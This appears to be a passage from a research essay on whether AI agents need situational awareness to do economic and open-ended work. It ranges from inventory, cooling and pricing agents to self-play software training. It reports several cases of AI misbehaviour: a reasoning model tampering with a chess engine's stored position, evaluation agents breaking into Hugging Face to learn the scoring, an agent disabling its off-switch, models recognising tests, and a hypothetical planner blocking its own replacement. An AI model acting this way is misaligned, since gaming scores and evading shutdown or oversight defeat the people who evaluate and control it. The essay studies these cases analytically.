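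A program that knew how its forecasts affected the outcome could have solved $f = 10 + f/2$ and reached 20 at once. It could work out the rule from only two of its old forecasts and their outcomes, which is very little information about its own behaviour.

Retraining does not always settle on a forecast that comes true. If the outcome is 50 minus 1.5 times the forecast, as might happen when people avoid a place they expect to be crowded, 20 is again the forecast that comes true. But if a program starts by forecasting 22, the outcome is 17. If it then forecasts 17, the outcome is 24.5, and if it forecasts 24.5, the outcome is 13.25. Each error is 1.5 times as large as the last. Here a program needs some account of how its forecasts affect the outcome.

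Even when retraining does settle, the stable forecast need not be the best one. Take the first rule again, but suppose that the outcome now varies randomly around 10 plus half the forecast, with a variance equal to the forecast. Higher forecasts then make the world less predictable. The average squared error of a forecast $f$ is

$$\left(10 - \tfrac{f}{2}\right)^2 + f$$

Retraining still leads to a forecast of 20, which has an average squared error of 20. A forecast of 18 has a lower average squared error, 19. It is too low by 1 on average, but it reduces the variance of the outcome, which more than makes up for that.

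A program could find the forecast of 18 without a self-model by treating the forecast as an action, trying different numbers and keeping the one with the lowest average error. AIXI could do the same, since its hypotheses describe how observations depend on actions. The program would then publish a forecast that it could have made more accurate on average, and influence the world to improve its score, without representing itself as the cause.

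Other cases have several stable forecasts. Suppose that depositors withdraw their money if a program puts the chance of a bank's collapse above 50%, and that the bank collapses if and only if they do. Forecasts of 0% and 100% both come true, and retraining never moves the program from one to the other. Modeling its own influence would not help a program scored only on accuracy choose between them, because both get a perfect score.

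## Narrow learning agents in markets and company operations

Companies use learning agents to order stock and run cooling plants, and economists have simulated agents that set prices or trade on private information. These agents learn from numbers such as sales, temperatures and earlier prices. The inputs their developers describe include nothing about who trained the agents or who can switch them off, so these cases show how much economic work is possible without situational awareness.

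### Ordering stock at Amazon and Alibaba

A retailer loses sales if it orders too little and ties up money in unsold goods if it orders too much. In *Deep Inventory Management*, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) trained an agent at Amazon to decide how many units of each product to order. The agent's reward is sales revenue minus the cost of the goods it buys.

The agent trained on a replay of real past demand, prices and costs, in which the software recalculated how much stock the agent's own orders would have left in the warehouse. Past sales understate demand whenever a product ran out, so the team corrected them using visits to the product's web page. For example, if 600 visits led to 60 sales before a product sold out, then 400 visits afterwards would have led to 40 more at the same rate. The replay would therefore use a demand of 100 units.

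In the real trial, the team randomly divided 10,000 products between the agent and Amazon's existing ordering system. Over 26 weeks, the agent held about 12% less stock (±6 points), and revenue did not differ significantly. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) later applied the method to perishable goods, products with two sources of supply, and the removal of unsold stock.

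Madeka and colleagues assume that the agent's orders do not affect demand or prices, and the replay is valid only if that is true. Under this assumption, the agent needs no model of its own effect on the market, unlike a program whose forecasts change the outcomes they predict. If large orders led suppliers to raise their prices, the replay would not show it.

*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a single policy that since October 2025 has reordered every product Alibaba itself stocks and sells on its marketplace Tmall, which comes to more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. The policy's inputs include demand forecasts, upcoming promotions, delivery times and the stock already on hand or on order.

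The network sets a target for total stock, and a built-in rule orders whatever is missing. With a target of 500 units, 320 in the warehouse and 100 on the way, it orders 80. A second built-in rule ties the target to past and forecast demand. In a test on later data, the share of days that ended out of stock was 10 percentage points higher for the same learning method without these two rules, and goods stayed in the warehouse six days longer.

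Alibaba extended the policy to most of these products in April 2025. Imported goods then spent about one day less in stock and domestic goods two days less, with no clear change in how often products ran out. This evidence is weaker than Amazon's because Alibaba compared the results with a simulation of its old system. The company estimates that the change saves 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs. A 2024 pilot had cut time in stock by 9.5 days, but Alibaba had picked problem products with a lot of room for improvement.

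### Cooling buildings

A cooling agent has to account for its effects on its surroundings, since its settings determine how cold the water gets and how much power the machines draw. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested such an agent at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the agent reads 50 measurements, such as temperatures and water flow, and chooses 12 settings, including which machines to run. Its reward is the negative of the energy used.

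The agent samples about 100,000 combinations of settings and predicts the energy use and later measurements for each. It discards those likely to break a limit and usually picks the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. For three months, the agent and a conventional controller from Trane, a supplier of building control systems, ran each site on alternate days. The agent used 9% less energy than Trane's controller at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept the buildings just as comfortable.

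Early versions of the prediction model often predicted energy use from the conditions alone, without using the agent's own actions. They were trained on records from the old controller, which followed fixed rules and often left settings unchanged, so the records contained few examples of what other settings would do. AlphaZero's network also leaves out facts that never vary, but the cooling agent needed to know how its actions affected energy use. The engineers caught the fault by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction changed as they expected from their knowledge of the equipment. They then favoured the more varied data from days when the agent was in control.

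The agent also learned to compensate for some badly calibrated sensors, which amounts to a simple body model.

Later figures for data centres are somewhat higher. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites energy savings of 14–21% that Zhan and colleagues reported in 2025 from a working data centre. It treats Google's 2016 claim of a 40% cut in cooling energy more cautiously, because critics objected that the claim lacked peer review and reproducibility. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) argues that evidence from real use has not kept up with the algorithms.

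### How simple agents learn to charge high prices

Pricing is more strategic, because a rival can respond to every change. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two competing firms that each used Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. In every period, both firms chose one of 15 prices at the same time. The cheaper product attracted more customers, but not all.

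Each agent keeps a table of estimated future profits. The table has a row for every pair of prices the two firms could have charged in the previous period and a column for every price the agent could charge now, which makes 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The agent finds the row for the last two prices and usually charges the price with the highest entry. Sometimes it picks a price at random instead, very often at first and almost never by the end. It then observes its profit $r$ and the new pair of prices $s'$, and updates the entry it used:

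$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

In the main experiment, $\alpha$, the weight on new information, is 0.15, and $\delta$, which discounts later profits, is 0.95. If the old entry is 5.0, the profit is 0.3 and the highest entry in the new row is 5.2, the new entry is 0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2), or about 5.04.

A price cut raises the agent's profit in the current period. But if the rival responds by cutting its price too, the agent moves to a row of the table with lower values, and the update uses these to lower its estimate for cutting. After enough repetitions, the agent stops cutting. The table includes the rival only as one of the two previous prices, and nothing in it represents a cartel, a law or the agent's own firm.

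The agents' profits averaged 85% on a scale where 0% is the profit under competition and 100% is a monopoly's profit. The average fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. When the team forced one agent to cut its price for a single period, the other typically cut its price next, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the agent forced to cut first ended up worse off. Agents that gave little weight to the future ($\delta$ = 0.35) reached only 16%, as one would expect if the prospect of retaliation keeps prices up.

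### Whether the agents punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to collude by punishing each other's price cuts. Other economists think the agents simply stopped experimenting too soon. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes work in which algorithms with limited exploration reached high prices even though they stored too little about the past to make threats. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learning firms lock in high prices once they stop experimenting.

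The most thorough test is in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026). They trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same simulated market, then switched learning off and examined the finished tables. A forced price cut had the effect that Calvano and colleagues described. In 960 pairs, however, the rival also lowered its price after a forced price *increase*, which confirmed an earlier finding by Epivent and Lambin. In 914 pairs, every possible combination of prices led back to the same price or cycle of prices, so high prices would have returned after any disturbance, whether or not anybody had cheated.

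Each agent also played against a scripted rival that keeps its price high until it is undercut, then charges the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the agents undercut this rival. An agent that anticipated retaliation would not have done so.

Their strongest evidence is that the best long-term plan against the same rival would have raised an agent's profits by 17.5% on average, although a single price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as in the original study. In five pairs trained until they met Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the gain was still 10.4%. If the price drops were an effective deterrent, such plans would not raise profits. The agents had not found these plans when the experiments ended.

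I find this more convincing than the original interpretation, though it makes little difference to customers, because the average price was still two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. This interpretation does mean that these agents are far from superhuman, since a competitor with an accurate model of their pricing rule could take advantage of them, even if it knew nothing about its own training.

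The effect also depends on the set-up. At typical settings, Calvano and colleagues' agents needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is eight years if prices change every five minutes. With 100 possible prices instead of 15, their agents still gained 70% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn over competition. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a much steeper decline, with prices falling from 64% of the way to the monopoly level with 15 possible prices to 24% with 100. However, they measured prices rather than profits and trained their agents for a fixed time.

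Coordination is also largely specific to each pair. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained agents new partners, the profit figure fell from 85% to about 20%. It then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, because the agents were still learning. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso gave agents new partners with learning turned off, their price measure fell from 67% to 13%. Similarly, DORA played Diplomacy well only with copies of itself.

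Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. A study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, cited by Calvano and colleagues, found that over a third of the sellers had automated their pricing by 2015. Assad and colleagues found in 2024 that pricing algorithms had affected competition between German petrol stations. But firms rarely disclose how their software works, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports little evidence that Q-learning is common in pricing. Market data can show that prices rose after firms adopted algorithms, but not whether the algorithms punish price cuts.

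### Simulated traders with private information

Trading on private information is costly because buying pushes up the price and so reveals the information. In an invented example, two traders know an asset is worth $12 more than its price, and each unit they buy adds $1 to the price both of them pay. If each buys four units, the price rises by $8 and each trader earns 4 × $4 = $16. If each buys only three, the price rises by $6 and each earns 3 × $6 = $18. Both earn more by buying less, but either could then earn $20 by buying four while the other buys three.

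*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes a simulated market in which reinforcement learners face a dilemma of this kind. The agents sustained profits above the competitive level "without agreement, communication, or intent". A 2023 version of the paper describes them as "unaware" of collusion. Their restraint makes the market less efficient, because prices reflect less of what the traders know. In the example above, the price moves $6 towards the true value instead of $8.

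Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes two ways this happens. Agents can learn to punish others for departing from the pattern, using the market price as the trigger. Or they can all share the same learning biases, which makes punishment unnecessary. The second explanation resembles the one Lopes de Moraes and De Losso give for high prices.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which the Wharton paper itself rules out. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) likewise notes that not all high prices set by algorithms are collusion. The objection matters legally because the law usually looks for an agreement. It doesn't change the simulated result, but nobody can infer from a simulation how often real trading agents behave this way.

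### What people do for these agents

The cases have a similar structure, whether the agent works for a company or in a simulation:

| Agent | Objective | Choices | Source of experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon ordering | Revenue minus purchase costs | Order size | Replayed sales data | About 12% less stock, similar revenue |
| Alibaba ordering | Few stock-outs, short storage | Order size | Replayed sales data | One to two days less in stock |
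| Cooling | Low energy use within limits | 12 settings | Records from the building | 9% and 13% less energy |
| Pricing | Discounted profit | 15 prices | Simulated market | 85% of the possible extra profit |

People had to put each job into this form, which for the cooling agent meant writing down what counts as acceptable. Facility managers could easily recognise a bad situation but found it hard to list every limit in advance. They and the engineers eventually set 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the measurements. Sometimes no setting could satisfy all the limits, and people had to decide which ones to relax. The building's own control system also checked each action and could change it before it reached the machines.

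Experience is also scarce. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists reliance on accurate simulators among the main limits on what reinforcement learning has achieved. The cooling project managed without a simulator, but the building produced only about 300 records a day, and old records became less accurate as equipment wore and sensors drifted.

Alibaba's policy is the best case for automation, since it makes more than a million kinds of ordering decision with one network, but people still decide what it should aim for. The cost of a lost sale is hard to estimate because nobody sees the customers who would have bought an out-of-stock item. Alibaba therefore scores the policy on how often goods run out and how long they stay in stock, and its staff set the balance between the two. In one test, they treated a one-point reduction in stock-outs as worth about two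 days of storage. The company's software automatically converts the goals staff choose into reward weights.

Staff also designed the two ordering rules, tested competing learning methods on past data and introduced the chosen one in stages. They aim to retrain the policy about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data. Alibaba relies on this schedule and on people who watch the results, whereas a policy that could detect its own forecasts getting worse might trigger retraining earlier.

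The policy receives the supplier, the delivery time and the upcoming promotions as inputs, so somebody else has already made those decisions. It cannot drop a supplier, launch a product or conclude that Tmall should stop selling a category. Pricing and trading agents have equally narrow choices, yet in simulation they keep prices high or hide information from a market without representing themselves, so these strategic effects clearly don't require self-knowledge. But each of these agents makes one recurring decision inside a business that other people run. Carlsmith considers whether many narrow systems could together run a whole company, which none of these projects attempted.

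## Extending the cases to open-ended work

For work as broad as running a company, the extrapolation claim rests mostly on argument, along with a few attempts to apply AlphaZero's methods more widely. Some experts doubted early on that those methods would carry over. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos said, "I'm not sure the ideas in AlphaZero generalize readily" (Quanta Magazine, 2018).

### Arguments that narrow systems could be enough

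Carlsmith expects companies to have strong reasons to build strategically aware systems, but he also gives one of the best arguments against this view. People have often claimed that an AI will need some ability to do a task because humans use that ability for it, and he thinks the record of such claims is quite poor. For example, it is unclear whether AlphaStar does any high-level planning, though one might have expected StarCraft to require it. The self-driving cars of 2021 also had little of the broad understanding of what is going on that one might have expected driving to require.

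These examples have a selection problem, though. An AI can refute the claim that a task requires some ability only by doing the task without that ability. If a task does require an ability that no AI has, no AI will do the task, and the claim will never show up as a mistake. The record of refuted claims is a good reason not to be confident that running a company requires self-knowledge, but weak evidence that it doesn't.

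Carlsmith also describes how several narrow systems might together do the strategic planning of a chief executive:

- One system proposes plans.
- Another predicts what each plan would do to the company's long-term earnings.
- Another predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider the plan legal and ethical.
- Another splits the chosen plan into tasks and assigns them to further systems.

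None of these systems needs to be trying to raise the company's earnings, but the combination does so. Carlsmith concludes that the combination is itself a strategically aware planner, so the example supports the extrapolation claim less than it first seems to.

The strategic awareness would be mainly in the system that predicts earnings. Suppose spending $1 million on computing power for the planning systems would increase earnings by $3 million. A good predictor has to rate this proposal highly, which requires estimating the effects of more computing power. If another proposal would stop the directors from replacing the planning systems, the predictor has to estimate the effect of that too. It could make both estimates without any information that it is one of those systems, so the company's planning could have strategic awareness even if no component has a model of itself.

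Splitting up the work lets people do some of the steps, such as judging whether a plan is ethical. Carlsmith expects this to become harder to sustain as the automated parts get faster and people slow them down. In a later essay, he still thinks it likely that AI systems without strategic or situational awareness could do a lot of useful intellectual work, as could systems that plan only for short periods. Many jobs are short, though one of his examples, helping a company to grow over five years, is not.

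Byrnes's *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* proposes a more ambitious system, which could invent new technology without any concept of itself. It would learn by filling in missing pieces of data from the internet, much as a language model does. Its operators would then ask for the least improbable scenario in which somebody discovers a cure for cancer within ten years. If the system described a university laboratory combining two therapies, people would combine those therapies themselves.

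In Byrnes's example, a kind of self-model returns when the operators ask a second question. By then, newspapers have reported that an AI oracle in Mexico found the cure, and the system reads the news. If the operators now ask about Alzheimer's disease, the system may predict that scientists in Mexico will find a cure by consulting their oracle. To say what they will find, it has to predict the oracle's answer, so it builds a model of itself from public information without knowing that it is the oracle. Byrnes suggests asking instead for a cure discovered by a group without access to any AI oracle.

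Even if this worked, it would support extrapolation only to answering questions, whereas running a company requires an agent. Byrnes says in a footnote that a self-unaware *agent* would immediately start modelling itself and adjusting its behaviour to the model, unless there is a trick he has not thought of.

### Arguments for strategically aware systems

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect strategically aware planners, and puts the most weight on their usefulness. Planning with a model of the world helps most in complex, unfamiliar settings with few chances for trial and error. He thinks selling products, running experiments and pursuing political goals are often like this. A planner in such settings also has to understand the people and institutions it deals with, including who has power over what.

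Open-ended work offers far fewer trials than the cases where narrow agents do well. The simulated pricing agents took about 850,000 periods to settle. A company that made one strategic decision a week would need more than 16,000 years to make that many. An agent for such decisions has to get most of its knowledge elsewhere. The obvious sources are what people have written and a simulator, but nobody has a simulator for a whole economy.

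Carlsmith's second reason is that, with the available techniques, the cheapest way to automate a task may produce a system with some strategic awareness even if the task does not require it. He compares this to a world where flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables, so people have an incentive to make flammable tables although nobody wants them to burn. He noted in 2021 that training on large amounts of internet text was ill-suited to limiting what a system understands about its strategic situation. Language models have since become the main tool for automating office work. This fits his argument well, but it does not show whether the work required strategic awareness.

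His remaining reason is that awareness could arise as a by-product. Even a system trained to predict text might develop internal planning because planning helps with that task, and its developers might not be able to tell. A capable system might also infer strategically important facts from information that seemed harmless. For example, deleting every document that names the company behind a model would not help much if the model could work out the name from the remaining documents.

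A commenter objected to Byrnes on similar grounds, arguing that a predictor benefits from knowing it affects the world, and doubted that anybody knows how to build one that would not learn this. Suppose researchers choosing between therapies A and B test A 60% of the time without advice, but if a respected oracle names one of the therapies, they test that one 90% of the time. An oracle that ignores its own influence names A and gives it a 60% chance, which is 30 points too low. An oracle that allows for its influence can correctly say 90%, but it could also name B, say 90% and be just as accurate. The knowledge that improves its forecast also lets it choose between two outcomes, which Byrnes hoped to rule out.

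This reply has a limit. The oracle can learn about its influence only if its earlier answers affected the data it learns from, and its operators could prevent that by training it only on text from before its first answer. The operators of a business agent can't do the same, since its decisions are supposed to have effects. But an agent can learn the effects of its decisions from its own records, as the pricing agents did. The commenter's point therefore gives much more reason to think an agent needs a model of its own effects than to think it needs to know it is an AI.

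### Whether AlphaZero could become a general agent

Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, argue from AlphaZero's desires that it cannot become a general agent, meaning one that can act in many different kinds of situation. On the standard philosophical account they use, action requires both beliefs and desires. To desire something, in their sense, is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about, and involves no feeling.

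They call a desire productive if it can direct behaviour across a wide range of situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because, together with the belief that there is salad nearby, it gives rise to a desire to eat the salad. AlphaZero's desire to arrange pieces on a digital board into a winning position can give rise to a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but not to desires about anything beyond the board. If AlphaZero wanted to win chess matches in general, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

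The argument then depends on how agents acquire desires. Looking out of the window can correct a belief that it is raining, but no observation can correct a desire for rain. According to Jebari and Lundborg, new desires must come from existing ones or from an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection. They add that a desire cannot generate one more productive than itself, so AlphaZero would remain a specialist however good it became at chess.

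This argument seems correct for a fully trained copy of AlphaZero, which outputs only moves. More search or a better evaluation changes which move it plays. The argument is much weaker for a system that is still in training. *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence* objects that the argument cannot explain how an AI gets its first desire. An untrained network has no desires, and it gains some because the training algorithm changes its parameters. If the training is varied enough, the same process might produce a general agent. Whether training counts as an outside influence depends on whether one regards the training algorithm as part of the agent. A commenter adds that a language model could acquire agency by predicting text written by people, who are agents.

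Jebari and Lundborg grant that people could build a general agent on purpose, but they dispute the idea that a specialised one would become general by improving itself. An example they discuss, from the physicist Max Tegmark, suggests how much depends on training. In a simple game, a character earns points by saving sheep and can be killed by a wolf. Tegmark says the computer playing the game acquires a desire to stay alive. Jebari and Lundborg reply that it has merely learned a sequence of moves and would not avoid other predators. That is plausible for a program trained in a single maze with one wolf, but one trained in thousands of mazes with different predators might well avoid a new one.

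The argument also does not directly support either side of the dispute about self-knowledge. If open-ended work requires productive desires, AlphaZero cannot do it, which counts against extrapolating from AlphaZero itself. But a rabbit is a general agent by this definition and knows nothing about the natural selection that shaped its desires, so general agency does not require situational awareness, at least at a rabbit's level.

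### Agents trained on many simulated tasks

DeepMind has tried this more varied kind of training. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents that learned by reinforcement learning in XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds with ramps, coloured objects and other players. XLand also generates goals, such as bringing a purple sphere close to a yellow pyramid or staying out of an opponent's sight. The last generation of agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. They could then make progress in games that DeepMind had kept out of training, including forms of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, often by trying things until they met the goal.

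Its successor, AdA, also has to work out hidden rules, such as that two objects may turn into a third when they touch. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team, describes how AdA gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones, while its network's weights stay fixed. On unfamiliar tasks, it improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as human players did.

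These agents receive their goal as an input, so a single network can pursue a huge number of goals. In Jebari and Lundborg's terms, the agents' desires are far more productive than AlphaZero's. Those desires came from training, which fits both the paper's concession about outside influences and the objection to that concession. AdA also uses a record of its own attempts. Nothing it learned from contained information about DeepMind or how AI systems are trained, so it is good evidence that an agent can handle varied tasks and learn quickly without situational awareness.

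XLand supplies a fixed list of actions, a complete simulator and an automatic score, so this is not open-ended work, despite the titles of these papers. Its tasks vary a great deal, but all share one simulated physics and involve no customers or laws. AdA also learned only about as quickly as people, which falls short of the superhuman skill that AlphaZero showed.

### Self-play for software agents

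Software is closer to ordinary work, because real projects are large and untidy. Wei and colleagues trained a single 32-billion-parameter language model on two jobs. In one, it damages the code of a real software project and weakens its tests so that they no longer catch the damage. In the other, it sees which tests must pass and tries to repair the code.

The repairer's reward is +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The bug-maker's reward depends on $s$, the share of repair attempts that succeed, usually out of eight:

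$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - 1.8\,s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1 \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \end{cases}$$

The bug-maker receives a reward of −1 for an invalid bug, 0.775 for a bug that one of eight attempts repairs, and 0.1 for one that half of the attempts repair. It therefore does best with hard bugs, but if it makes them too hard, all eight attempts may fail. By this formula, its average reward is highest when each attempt has about a one in four chance of success.

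Training raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The model also did better throughout training than a copy that learned from issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. Making bugs and repairing them both contributed to the gain, since a version that practised only making bugs got worse and one that practised only repairing bugs from earlier runs improved less.

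This result does not show that self-play can replace human knowledge, because the model had learned from human text and code before self-play began. Wei and colleagues also argue for keeping human data. Chess is zero-sum, so both sides have to improve at it. The bug-maker, however, only has to reach a certain failure rate, and a clever one could do so without teaching the repairer anything. It could write code that fails at random three times out of four and scramble the whole project so that nobody can find the cause. It could also settle on one narrow kind of difficulty, such as multiplying longer and longer numbers.

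They say that a bug-maker without "an awareness of its own setting" might not find such strategies, even if it were superintelligent. A lack of situational awareness would then be useful, because the training works only while the bug-maker doesn't exploit its role. But it isn't a reliable safeguard, since trial and error can produce similar behavior. For example, the agent in the grid experiment learned to disable its off-switch without knowing what a switch was.

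Their other argument for human data is about dealing with people. In the Ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. A player who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, so an agent that had practised with copies of itself might offer one dollar out of ten, which people often reject as unfair. Self-play is also likely to make an agent's language drift from human language, even if the agent starts out fluent. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend basing the bugs on many varied real projects and stopping the self-play before the bug-maker perfects its strategy.

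### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, has founded Ineffable Intelligence to build agents that learn from experience. The company was incorporated in November 2025, according to The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence*. Fortune (2026) reports that it raised $1.1 billion the following April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in European history. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investor, says the company aims to build agents that discover new knowledge for themselves, beyond the limits of human data. The company calls such a system a "superlearner", a term also used in Google Cloud and Ineffable Intelligence's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission* (2026), which announced a deal for computing power.

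So far Ineffable has shown that investors believe in Silver's record. The Next Web argues that AI investment in general rewards a researcher's credibility more than existing capabilities. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expects Ineffable's first public result, paper or demonstration in about February 2028, with a range from February 2027 to June 2030. It considers games or simulated environments the most likely field for the first headline result, at 33%. Such a result might be impressive, but it would be another case like AlphaZero.

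The most relevant published work comes from one of the company's recruits. The Next Web's *Ineffable Intelligence names six cofounders, Fortune reports* describes DiscoRL, a computer-discovered learning rule that beat every existing rule on the Atari benchmark. This is a step towards agents that need less human design, though the result also comes from games.

If Ineffable did build an agent that could run a business without having learned from human text, the dispute would change a great deal. But whether the agent lacked situational awareness would depend on where it got its experience. If it trained in a simulator that left out its own computers and engineers, it would lack that awareness, as AlphaZero does. In the real world, engineers would interrupt it, change its reward and limit its computing power. Because these interventions would affect its results, training would reward it for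 learning about them.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. If they are right, the simulator looks like the less promising route, because an agent for open-ended work will have to keep learning outside it, where it will come across evidence about itself. The agent might still organise that evidence quite differently from a model that had read about AI.

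### What language-model agents can do

Language-model agents already do a good deal of open-ended work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) observes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers increasingly use them for long, multi-step tasks, with growing autonomy. A game program or an ordering agent cannot attempt such tasks because it can output only moves or order sizes.

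Language models also show much more situational awareness. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, for example, the models could usually tell a transcript of a test from one of real use. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind AISI's article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor such agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

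Specialised programs have been far stronger at chess than general-purpose language models. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* points out that Stockfish has a rating of about 3,700, more than 800 points above the highest any person has achieved. OpenAI's o3 won a tournament between general-purpose models on Kaggle in August 2025, and the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, who was commentating, estimated its rating at around 1,200. That was only an impression, and newer models may be much better. But if Carlsen was roughly right, the standard rating formula implies that o3 would score about one point in every 1.8 million games against Stockfish.

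Stockfish's specialisation makes it worse at judging some positions. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives an example in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them. People can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish misjudges it.

Language models can also win in ways that a chess engine cannot represent. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues told several models to beat a strong engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes tampered with the stored position, although nobody had suggested it. This requires understanding that the game is data on a computer, the connection that Byrnes said a chess program cannot make. A general agent can also use the skill of any narrow program it has access to, for example by running Stockfish and copying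 its moves, but Stockfish cannot use a language model's skills.

### Why the comparison does not settle the question

It is tempting to conclude from all this that open-ended work requires situational awareness, since the agents that do such work have it and the agents that play board games don't. But the two groups also differ in what they learned from:

| System | Learned from human text | Kind of work | Situational awareness |
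|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | No | Board games | None by design |
| AdA | No | Simulated tasks with automatic scores | None by design |
| Wei and colleagues' agent | Yes | Repairing software to pass tests | Not measured |
| Current language-model agents | Yes | Software, research and office work | Substantial |

A model learns how to do open-ended work from text about business, science and programming, and learns about its own situation from text about AI. A model trained on both kinds of text will be competent and aware of its situation, even if the awareness contributes nothing to the competence. Comparing stronger models with weaker ones does not show whether awareness improves competence, because a model that learns more from its text will probably learn more about both subjects.

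Awareness can also raise a model's scores without improving its work. A model that recognises a test may try harder, or guess what the graders want. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An investigation published that August by METR, an independent evaluator, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. Knowledge of the scoring could pass for competence on a benchmark, but an employer would have no use for it.

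Some self-knowledge probably helps with long tasks. An agent that knows it can keep only a limited amount of text in view can write notes before it loses track. One that knows it cannot telephone a supplier can ask a person to do it. These facts concern the agent's memory and tools, and it could learn them without knowing who trained it or whether anyone is testing it. An experiment should therefore examine this practical knowledge separately from knowledge about training and oversight.

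### An experiment that would separate the two

Researchers could train three language models with the same design and computing power. The first would learn from ordinary text. The second would learn from the same text without documents about AI systems, the companies that develop them, or how people train and test them. The third would learn from the ordinary text with an equal amount removed about an unrelated technical subject, such as aviation, to measure the effect of removing text in general. All three would then go through the same reinforcement learning on the same tasks, with the same description of their tools and memory limits and no mention of AI.

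The researchers would first have to check that the deletion had worked, for example by asking the models to answer in German if they are AIs, or to sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models would then do open-ended work, such as managing a small online shop for several months or maintaining software. Specialists would grade the results without knowing which model had produced them. None of the tasks should be about AI, because the second model would lack the knowledge to do them well.

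If the second model did worse than the third, the researchers would give it a short account of what it is, how it was trained and who oversees it, and test it again. The main possibilities are these:

| Result for the model without text about AI | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| It does as well as the third model and remains unaware | Awareness is a by-product of learning from text |
| It does worse, but recovers once it has the account | Awareness contributes to competence |
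| It does worse and does not recover | The deletion removed other useful knowledge |
| It becomes aware during reinforcement learning | The tasks themselves reveal facts about its situation |

In the last case, the researchers would also want to know whether the model's work improved as it became aware. If the work did not improve, the model may simply have picked up facts that happened to be available.

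Small differences would be hard to detect. If the models succeed at about half of the tasks, each would have to attempt roughly 1,600 tasks to give the researchers an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. They would also need several training runs of each kind, since two runs on identical data can differ by chance. The greatest obstacle is cost, because the models have to be large enough to do open-ended work. Researchers could use small models to test whether the deletion removes awareness, but they would learn little about running a shop.

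Researchers could use fewer resources by taking an existing agent, finding the activations that represent being an AI or being tested, and suppressing them while the agent works. For comparison, they would have to suppress unrelated activations of the same size, because any interference can make a network perform worse. Even then, a drop in performance would be hard to interpret, because a model that has always had this information may have learned to rely on it for tasks that another model could learn to do without it.
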